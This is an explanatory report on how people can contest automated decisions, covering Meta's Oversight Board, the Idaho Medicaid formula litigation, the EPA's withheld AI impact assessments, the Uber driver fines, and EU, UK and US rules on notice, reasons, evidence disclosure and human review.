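The review body has no rights. Its seven carefully chosen members would depend on the department for the complaint, the evidence and the budget. Even a willing department may be unable to give them access to the model, because it sees the model only if the vendor agrees. A member who wants to know how the model treats old addresses therefore needs permission from both the department and the vendor.

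The court has the powers that the review body lacks, but the recipient can hardly reach it, because she needs evidence of a pattern to get a hearing and can get that evidence only through a hearing. She might try to find other people on the list and compare their records with hers, but none of their letters mentioned a model, so they would not know they had anything in common.

The department opens, decides and pays for the review of its own system. It may do this conscientiously, but nothing on the map would stop it from quietly dropping the complaint.

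The map also helps to rank the repairs. A sentence in the letter saying that a model selected the recipient would be very easy to add, and every later step depends on it. A clause in the vendor's contract could give the review body's tester a right of access to the model and its logs, and the city has the most leverage to obtain that clause before it signs. Letting the body open reviews on its own initiative would achieve little by itself, because the members would still have to wait for documents after announcing an inquiry. In real cities, statutes fill some of the map's cells by giving people a right to reasons or to a copy of their data.

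The recipient is in a much stronger position when she contests the caseworker's decision to cut her off. She knows her payments stopped, she has the bank statements and proof that she sent them on time, and she can appeal without the department's permission. In the invented city, she could win that appeal without learning that a model had selected her.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. A trust dating from October 2019 funds the Board. Much of the Board's procedure is public, so an outsider can work out much of who controls the evidence and the appeal. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes the procedure step by step but is not legally binding. The charter (Oversight Board, 2023) and the June bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) have more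 authority and differ from the rulebook on several points.

| The Board's position | On a single post | On Meta's policies and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the decision | Right, once someone appeals | Favour |
| Holds the evidence | Right to a basic file, favour beyond it | Favour |
| Can compel disclosure | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can run tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can open a review | Right, within limits | Favour, except through a case |
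| Decides the review | Right | Favour |
| Controls the money | Right to what is in the trust, favour after that | The same |
| Can enforce the result | Favour | Nothing |

A user whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, must first exhaust Meta's own appeals. She then has 15 days to ask the Oversight Board for a review. Meta can refer cases too, but the Board decides which ones to take. The Board's staff filter the submissions into a longlist, and a committee of Board members narrows it to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers check the shortlist and may exclude cases. The committee then chooses from the remaining cases by majority vote, though the bylaws let a majority of the full Board overrule it. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board has issued more than 200 binding rulings in roughly five years.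 That is around 40 a year for all of Meta's platforms, so an ordinary user who asks for a review has little reason to expect one.

Meta cannot use the legal check to exclude a case merely because it is embarrassing. The Oversight Board's bylaws rule out posts that Meta has already blocked after a valid report of illegality, and unlawful posts whose return could lead to criminal liability or government action against Meta, its staff or the Board's members. Meta must tell the Board which ground applies and why, and the Board's staff keep statistics on the exclusions. But Meta still decides whether a ground applies, which is uncomfortable in cases about government pressure, where users may have the most to gain from an outside review.

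Each standard Oversight Board case goes to a panel of five members, at least one from the region the post mainly affects. Assignment is otherwise random, subject to availability, and the Board does not publish the panellists' names. All five must vote. If they cannot agree, the majority decides and the decision records any dissent. The draft then goes to the whole Board. The rulebook calls this step approval, but under the Board's charter a majority of the other members can only send the case to a new panel. Urgent cases and summary decisions skip the full-Board vote. The Board can use summary decisions when Meta has already admitted its mistake.

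The timetable has also become longer. The Oversight Board's rulebook sets a target of 90 days from receiving an appeal to deciding it. The 2025 bylaws allow up to 90 days to select a case, and the Board then aims to decide it within 90 days of announcing the selection. A user could wait six months, by which time a post about an election or a protest may no longer matter. Expedited cases take at most 30 days, but users cannot demand expedited review. Meta can request it, and the co-chairs can choose it only with Meta's consent.

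#### What the Board may see

For every case the Board takes, Meta gives it the post, basic information about the people involved, the history of Meta's actions and the policy reason for the decision. A panel can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post or how Meta treated similar ones. Meta may refuse if it determines that the Board does not reasonably need the information, that supplying it is not technically feasible, that it is legally privileged, or that it raises legal, privacy or safety concerns.

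Some of Meta's refusals to give the Board information will be justified, since the file on one user's post can reveal a lot about other people. However, Meta decides what its own reviewers need. The charter lets the Board "request" information but gives it no way to overrule a refusal. Panels can use outside experts, research and public comments to understand an unfamiliar slang word or the politics of a region, but they can't learn from these sources how often Meta's software makes the same mistake.

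That limitation matters more as Meta automates its moderation. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that the company has been moving more of its trust and safety work from people to automated systems. A panel can review one automated removal by reading the post, but somebody would have to run the system on many posts to find out whether it treats a dialect unfairly. The Oversight Board's charter limits the Board to the powers listed in the charter, which do not include testing Meta's systems.

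#### Binding decisions and advice

If the Board overturns a decision, Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also check for identical posts in a similar context, but acts on them only if it determines it has the technical and operational capacity. The charter calls the Board's decisions binding but sets no penalty for ignoring them. In the trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2025) last amended in December, Meta says only that it intends to follow them. Publicity is probably the Board's best protection, because Meta must report publicly what it does with each decision and would find it hard to hide a refusal.

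The Oversight Board's recommendations about Meta's policies are only advice. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it can decline to follow them. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share that Meta implemented at about 75%. This is a good record for advice, and some of the changes gave users more information. After the Board's guidance, for example, Meta gave people more specific notices when it removed posts at a government's request. According to Turner, the rate at which it notified people rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

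Meta also chooses which quarter of the recommendations not to follow. At the start of 2025, it announced that it would roll back fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board sharply criticised the changes that April, as Tolomia notes, but it had no power to reverse them. It also needs a request from Meta to begin a formal policy opinion, although it can propose topics and attach recommendations to the cases it decides.

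#### Who pays

Meta cannot take back the money it has paid into the Board's trust. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, may remove a Board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Amsterdam's new advisory council has no such protection.

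The Oversight Board's trust agreement does not place a general duty on Meta or anyone else to add funds. Under the bylaws, Meta reads the trust's annual reports and then decides how much more to give. Meta has paid over $280 million so far, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced more funding to keep the Board running through 2028, which he presented as a renewed commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Reuters reported the amount as $13 million, less than half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024, though it adds to money already in the trust.

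Platformer, citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta has already cut the Board's funding significantly, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it may stop paying after that. Platformer also mentions Meta's wish to save money for AI infrastructure, and the reported cuts do not show that Meta is punishing the Board for its criticism. But members who hope for funding after 2028 have a reason to be careful with Meta even if nobody threatens them.

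A second paying client would make the Board less dependent on Meta. Its members have argued that their experience would be useful to companies that make generative AI. According to Tolomia, such work would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta has not moved ahead with them. The trustees can amend the trust agreement only with Meta's consent, so the Board needs Meta's cooperation to take on other clients.

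### How institutions push back

The map of the Oversight Board comes mostly from its rules. Pi and colleagues studied what happens when people press a demand against an institution that resists. They collected disputes in which identifiable people took concrete action against an identifiable organisation. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and found 296 results. They also drew on two earlier academic studies and on news reports, and excluded manifestos, scholarly criticism and general online discussion. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They screened these and stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories.

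One researcher coded all 43 cases and wrote a timeline for each, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found evidence that the first coder had missed, and they settled these by discussion. Pi and colleagues identified six ways in which institutions respond:

- They deny responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity.
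- They deny the harm or play it down. Officials in Arkansas stressed that some people had gained hours of home care under a new formula, when nearly half had suffered large cuts.
- They restrict who can complain, and where. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
- They defend the algorithm, sometimes by blaming the staff who used it. After a false face match led to the arrest of a pregnant woman, Detroit's police chief put it down to "poor investigative work".
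- They keep the system secret. In Houston, the school district treated a formula for rating teachers as proprietary, which at first kept the teachers from examining it.
- They concede a little and delay the rest. Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on with the practice in the meantime.

Most of these responses target a particular part of the power map. Secrecy keeps evidence from the challenger, a dispute over jurisdiction stops her from opening a review, and delay makes it harder to enforce what she has won. Denying responsibility works best against someone who has left a party off her list. In the study's case table, institutions defended the algorithm in 20 disputes and avoided scrutiny in 16. These counts are rough. The article's text says Arkansas also restricted complaints and made limited concessions, but the table records neither.

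#### What shaped the outcomes

Challengers did better when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to someone's decision. Coalitions and press attention helped, as did presenting a single complaint as part of a wider pattern. Institutions gave way more readily when resisting was expensive and they had an alternative to the contested system. Challengers also needed someone with the authority to enforce the result. Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion under US copyright law. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU.

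Disputes over Stanford's distribution of Covid vaccines, the British exam grades of 2020 and two chatbots that gave harmful answers all ended within a year. In each of these four cases the harm was immediate, the culprit was obvious and the institution could easily back down. Britain, for instance, could go back to the grades that teachers had given. By contrast, a well-organised campaign by Google employees against a cloud contract with the Israeli government had no such effect. The contract barred Google from withdrawing its services.

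Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so even a large coalition needs someone with the power to enforce its demands. This is plausible, and it fits the invented city, where the power to open reviews would be little use without evidence. But the claim is strong for a study of 43 cases chosen for their variety, especially because the researchers knew how most of the disputes had ended before they looked for the causes.

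Outcomes can be sorted into four levels: individuals may receive money or regain a benefit; the institution may repair or abandon the system; laws, policies or wider practices may change; or the challengers may get little or nothing, at least so far. The levels do not have to follow one another. Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. In Arkansas, people received back pay while the state resisted an audit of the formula.

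Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards disputes that reached the courts or the news. It leaves out people who gave up after an unanswered appeal, so the study cannot show how often challenges succeed. The sample probably also makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because an institution that hides a system completely will not appear in the data.

### The assessment nobody outside may read

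A dispute with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how an institution can complete the required paperwork and still withhold it from its critics. US federal agencies must assess the impact of any "high-impact" AI tool before they deploy it, meaning any tool whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or significant effects on people's health, safety or rights. On 5 March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group used the Freedom of Information Act to request EPA records on its use of AI in assessing chemicals, including the screening tools it had used for seven of them.

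According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the only relevant records the EPA found were its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools. It withheld the assessments under a privilege that protects an agency's internal deliberations. It said it had no records in 13 other categories, which covered its general rules on AI and how it used the technology. The two groups announced in September that they were appealing.

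PEER is a party to the dispute, and its press release does not set out the EPA's reasons at length. The agency's argument has some basis, because an official completes the assessment before the agency deploys the tool, so the document does feed into a decision, and officials may write more frankly if they do not expect the public to read it. But the argument would apply to every such assessment. If it succeeds, agencies will have to consider the effects of their AI tools, but the people affected will not be able to check their reasoning. On a power map, the duty to write an assessment adds nothing to the public's column unless agencies must also disclose it.

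The EPA's response about the 13 categories may be harder to contest. A judge can examine a withheld document and order its release, but can't order the release of a record the agency never made.

Lawsuits have revealed how some other systems work. In American lawsuits, each side can obtain relevant documents from the other through a stage called discovery. Discovery in the Arkansas case revealed that the home care formula gave people too few hours and left out some medical conditions. In September 2025, a federal judge rejected the insurer UnitedHealth's attempt to limit discovery in a class action over an algorithm that allegedly helped to deny medical coverage. The plaintiffs had filed that suit almost two years earlier, so even people with a right to evidence may wait a long time to see it.

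### Fourteen years in Idaho

In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare over the way it set budgets for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The department used a formula, and some people whose support was cut could not find out how it had produced their new budgets. When the plaintiffs in the case, K.W. v. Armstrong, tried to examine the formula, the state claimed it was a trade secret.

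A power map of the dispute at that point would show the department holding nearly all the evidence and the plaintiffs almost none. So instead of relying on proof that the formula was wrong, the plaintiffs argued that the state had violated due process, the right to fair procedures before the government takes something away. They said people had lost support without any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts.

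The new argument changed what they had to prove. They needed the formula to show that it miscalculated budgets, but they could use the experiences of people who had tried to challenge it to show that nobody could. The state's insistence on secrecy also supported their case. Pi and colleagues credit this argument and pressure from a coalition with making a settlement possible in 2017. Idaho had to replace the tool and give people better rights of appeal.

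The state then failed to carry out the settlement on time. In March 2025 a court held the department in civil contempt and appointed a special master, an outside official who oversees compliance for the court. Idaho had still not finished in 2026. The plaintiffs won their settlement after five years and have waited about nine more for the state to carry it out.

The Houston teachers, who had also faced claims of secrecy and argued from due process, settled in the same year. Their school district agreed to stop firing teachers based on scores they had no way to challenge. The district only had to end a practice, while Idaho had to design a new tool and introduce it across the state, and the plaintiffs there relied on the department they had sued to do this work.

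## Legal rights to reasons, evidence and a second decision

The people who sued Idaho and the Houston school district relied on a general right to fair procedures, and the courts had to decide what that right required when a formula was used. Newer European and American laws spell out parts of the right for automated decisions, covering notice, reasons, evidence, human review and outside appeal. These laws often provide less than their headings suggest, and some of the rights are not yet in force.

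| Law | What it offers a claimant | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Information about automated decisions, human intervention, a chance to contest | In force since 2018, amendments under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, practical effect disputable |
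| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence in claims for injury or damage | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Disclosure, correction, reconsideration | Implementing rules still in draft in October 2026 |
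| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Human review and appeal when agencies use high-impact AI | Issued in April 2025 |

### Learning that a system was involved

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority published a survey in April 2026 in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. People also need to know that a machine was involved in their case.

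The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, obliges organisations to tell people about automated decisions. But the duty clearly applies only when software alone takes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. In the invented city, a caseworker stopped the recipient's payments, so the city could argue that it never had to tell her about the model. She might reply that no human chose her for re-examination. She would then have to show that the choice itself affected her significantly, which is hard because the check could have ended in her favour.

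The AI Act imposes a broader duty. Article 26(11) requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them, so the duty would apply even if a caseworker were involved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the deal EU legislators reached in May set fixed dates for this right, which starts in December 2027 for systems used in areas such as welfare and hiring.

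In the United States, people contesting a government agency's decision can rely on the Constitution. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of officials, companies and advocates, traces the duty to give notice to court rulings that long predate machine learning. Under these rulings, the agency's letter must be understandable to the recipient and give her a real opportunity to object. Landau and colleagues want agencies to go further and give two notices. The first would tell the public about a system before an agency adopts it, so that people could challenge it before it harmed many of them. The second would tell each person that automation contributed to a decision about her, and what she would have to present to contest it.

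Due process binds only governments, so it does not help someone whom a private employer has rejected. Federal agencies are also covered by a White House memorandum. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes the 2024 version, M-24-10, which required notice, human consideration and remedies for people who received an adverse decision. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which still asks agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Its minimum practices no longer include a separate duty to notify the people concerned, so the chance to appeal will mostly benefit those who find out some other way.

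### Reasons

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had run the check, how it had reached that result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but lawyers had argued for years about what this phrase meant.

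In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The ruling helps claimants because it ties the explanation to one person's data. If the invented city had to explain its selection like this, the recipient could find out that the former partner at her address had raised her score. She would learn less about whether living with a partner should raise anyone's score. National authorities are still working out the details. According to PPC Land, in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to explain individual score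 calculations, and in April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on how general an explanation may be.

#### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give her a right to a new decision, and it does not apply where other EU law already entitles her to the same explanation.

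High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also covers systems for screening job applicants, admitting students and scoring credit. The wording leaves room to argue about whether the invented city's model is covered. The city could object that its model does none of these things and only picks people for a caseworker to check. The recipient could answer that a re-examination is an assessment of eligibility and that the model is its first stage.

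It is also unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. The parts of the Act that legislators had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so the right formally exists. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. A claimant can argue that the list in Annex III is already clear enough to use, while a deployer can argue that no system on it is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The deployer's reading seems stronger, although it means that the right is in force but does not yet apply to any system.

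Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use only if the design changes significantly after the new rules start. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the invented city bought its model in 2025 and left it unchanged, its recipients might have to wait until that date for an explanation under the Act.

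#### What a useful reason contains

A comment on the October 2026 draft of Colorado's rules for its automated decisions law illustrates the difference between information and a reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which Kerry Thornhill filed with the state's law department, describes a hypothetical job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information". This gives her nothing to investigate. If the employer instead tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can check the record, ask whether the criterion applied to her, or dispute how the employer counted an earlier job.

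The comment also distinguishes the factors that produced a score from the employer's reasons for acting on it. Organisations can easily confuse the two. In the invented city, for instance, an old address may explain the recipient's score, but it does not explain why her caseworker thought her bank statements were missing. The comment contains a critic's proposals, which Colorado had not adopted when Thornhill filed it.

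### Access to evidence

A claimant who is given reasons learns what the organisation believes about her, but she may need documents to show that it is wrong. The easiest to get are the records about herself. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds on them, whether or not software made the decision, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. National law may restrict access, for example to protect a fraud investigation. If no restriction applied, the recipient in the invented city could use this right to find the outdated address, but not to get anyone else's records.

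Companies often answer requests that go beyond personal data by saying that the model is a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet Austria did so too, and an Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold material from the claimant must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the claimant's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. The company therefore cannot decide for itself what to withhold, whereas Meta can when its Oversight Board asks for information. But the authority or court may still decide that the claimant cannot see the material, and she would then have to trust someone else to notice anything wrong with it.

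A city can avoid much of this dispute when it buys the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter version of the workshop's recommendations, recommends that government contracts require vendors to provide contestability as a core feature and bar them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

#### Disclosure in a liability claim

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it contains the strongest disclosure rule in recent EU law. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume that the product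 was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

This rule makes the party that wants secrecy bear its consequences. Most people this report covers cannot use it, however, because the directive provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a stopped benefit or a lost job offer, or discrimination by itself. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could invoke the rule. The recipient in the invented city could do so only if losing the money made her ill in a way that doctors could document, and she would still have to connect the illness to a defect in the product.

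#### Evidence that goes to somebody else

The AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, ask the national regulator for AI products (the market surveillance authority) for documents created or maintained under the Act. Where necessary, the regulator must obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. An equality body could use these documents to look for patterns that no single claimant could see. The power will be more useful after December 2027, when providers of the listed systems have to produce much of the documentation.

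Documents are also of limited use if nobody can repeat the decision. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system must be able to produce the same output from the same inputs when a decision is challenged, which requires the agency to keep each version of the model, its parameters and a record of changes. Models can change while a challenge is under way, as when the French family benefits agency replaced its 2018 model during a lawsuit about it. An agency that deletes or overwrites an old model may have nothing left to disclose, even if a court orders it to.

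### A second decision by a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards. Decisions about public benefits will often fall under this third exception, so a claimant's rights may depend on what her parliament has written into that law.

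Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can say that it does not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about a loan applicant whom a bank had turned down after receiving a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it merely calculated scores and that the bank took the decision. That would have left the applicant without effective protection, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had decided nothing. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. A company that supplies a score may therefore owe people the protections of Article 22, even if another organisation refuses the application.

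#### Uber's drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, after a complaint on behalf of some 170 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French privacy regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed, and says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

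The fine is large, but a court may still overturn it. It also does not settle how much human review is enough, because the authority did not need to decide that if nobody reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that question in April 2023, in a case brought by other Uber drivers. Uber said its staff had reviewed the suspicions of fraud before removing those drivers. The court thought the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were.

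The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, proposes three tests for this. Reviewers must be able to reach a different result, and do so often enough to show that they can. They must see why the system flagged this particular person. They must also have the time, training and standing to disagree in front of a manager who would prefer that they didn't.

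These are sensible tests, but an override rate is hard to interpret. A reviewer who agrees with 99 outputs out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or the cases may be easy. The organisation could find out by slipping in files with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Lawfare's article adds that if the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", a claimant must be able to prove necessity to the reviewer with facts that the automated process left out. A reviewer who only checks whether the system applied its own criteria correctly will confirm decisions that the law does not allow. American rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance to many older people, reflect part of this idea. A doctor or another suitable professional must review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary, and the insurer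 must consider the individual patient's circumstances.

#### Britain's approach, and the EU's possible one

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and ministers may make regulations about what meaningful involvement includes. The Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. People in Britain therefore keep the right to a second decision but have weaker grounds for objecting to an automated first decision.

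The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that an organisation may use software alone even where a human could have decided. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing Article 22 remains the law until those negotiations end.

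### Going outside the organisation

Someone who still disagrees after an internal review can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. One complaint can have large effects, but they may take years. In the Uber case, the French human rights organisation that represented the drivers complained in 2020, Uber stopped the practice in 2022, and the fine came in 2026. The fine does not go to the drivers, who have to claim compensation for lost income separately.

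The AI Act also lets people complain to a regulator. The EU's AI Office is the regulator for AI systems on the largest online platforms and for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. It may act on a complaint but does not have to. Operators under investigation have a right to see the AI Office's file, but the provisions on its procedure include no such right for the person who complained.

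Rules for online platforms offer a more complete route for contesting decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give the user reasons and state whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. If the dispute continues, the user can take it to a certified outside body, usually for free or for a small fee. The main weakness of this route is that the outside body's decision does not bind the platform, whereas Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding decisions on single posts.

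In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. This removes one of the points at which people give up. Landau and colleagues stress that there are many such points for people on low incomes, who may face confusing forms, need time away from work or caring duties, and be unable to afford a lawyer.

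Whether payments continue during an appeal may matter more than any of these procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops payments, because a recipient who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. In the invented city, a rule that payments continue during an appeal would protect the recipient from the consequences of the lost bank statements, even if the appeal took a year. It would also cost the city money when the caseworker was right, which is why legislators often resist such rules.

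### Four ways to write a right to contest

American legal scholars classify rights of this kind by whether the law sets out the procedure in detail and whether it also defines people's substantive rights. This gives four models, each with an existing example.

| | Procedure left open | Procedure fixed in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right to contest only | GDPR, Article 22 | US copyright takedowns |
| Right to contest plus a substantive right | EU right to be forgotten | US credit card disputes |

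Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, but it does not set a deadline for the answer, specify who must review the case or define a wrong decision. An organisation can therefore adapt the procedure to its own field, but it can also design one that hardly anybody uses.

US copyright law sets out a far more specific procedure. A copyright owner sends a website a notice containing the information the law requires, and the site takes the material down. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, after which the site must put the material back within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The website never has to decide whether anyone infringed copyright, which is governed by other law. The procedure is fast and can handle many notices, but a careless notice can keep lawful material offline for two weeks.

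Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, for instance because the information is no longer relevant. This gives them a substantive claim, so a refusal can be legally wrong. But the search engine largely designs the process and makes the first decision on how to balance privacy against the public's interest in the information.

American credit card customers have a defined claim and a defined procedure for disputing billing errors. The law lists what counts as an error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. In the meantime, the company may not collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

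The credit card model would work well for the recipient's dispute with the invented city over her bank statements. Like a billing error, the dispute involves a fact to check and a known amount. The city could list the common mistakes, set a deadline and keep paying her until it had answered. The model suits her complaint about the selection less well, because no law yet defines a wrong selection, and a strict deadline might only encourage the city to reject such complaints quickly. Rules this detailed also become outdated when the technology changes.

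### What affected people need

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about what they would need to challenge a city's decision, using a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals as the example. People wanted to make sense of the decision together with the officials who handled it, and they looked to third parties for support, whereas lawmakers usually picture one person exercising one right against one organisation. The interviews suggest that a caseworker who answers the telephone may help people contest a decision as much as a longer explanation in the letter would.

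Yurrita Semperena also ran a crowdsourced experiment, using a loan application, to test the explanations, human oversight and appeal in Article 22. Explanations and a way to appeal made the information and procedure seem fairer to people. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight did the same, which raises a difficulty for laws that make human involvement the central protection. A further study found that human intervention did make a process seem fairer, but the effect depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where the data came from. It also suggested that human intervention should mean more than a person taking the final decision.

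A polite letter could make a decision seem fairer without making it more accurate. Abiri values perceived fairness for its own sake, because people accept authority more readily when they get understandable reasons and a credible second look. He proposes short letters of reasons in plain language, published timelines, and remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcome. But people can think an appeal is better than none and still object to the system, as the benefit recipients did in the study the Max Planck Society described.

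### How many people appeal, and how many win

Medicare Advantage has unusually good data on appeals. Insurers made almost 53 million decisions on requests for prior approval of treatment in 2024 and fully or partly refused about 4.1 million, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The figures do not show which refusals involved AI, so we cannot use them to judge whether software makes insurers more or less accurate.

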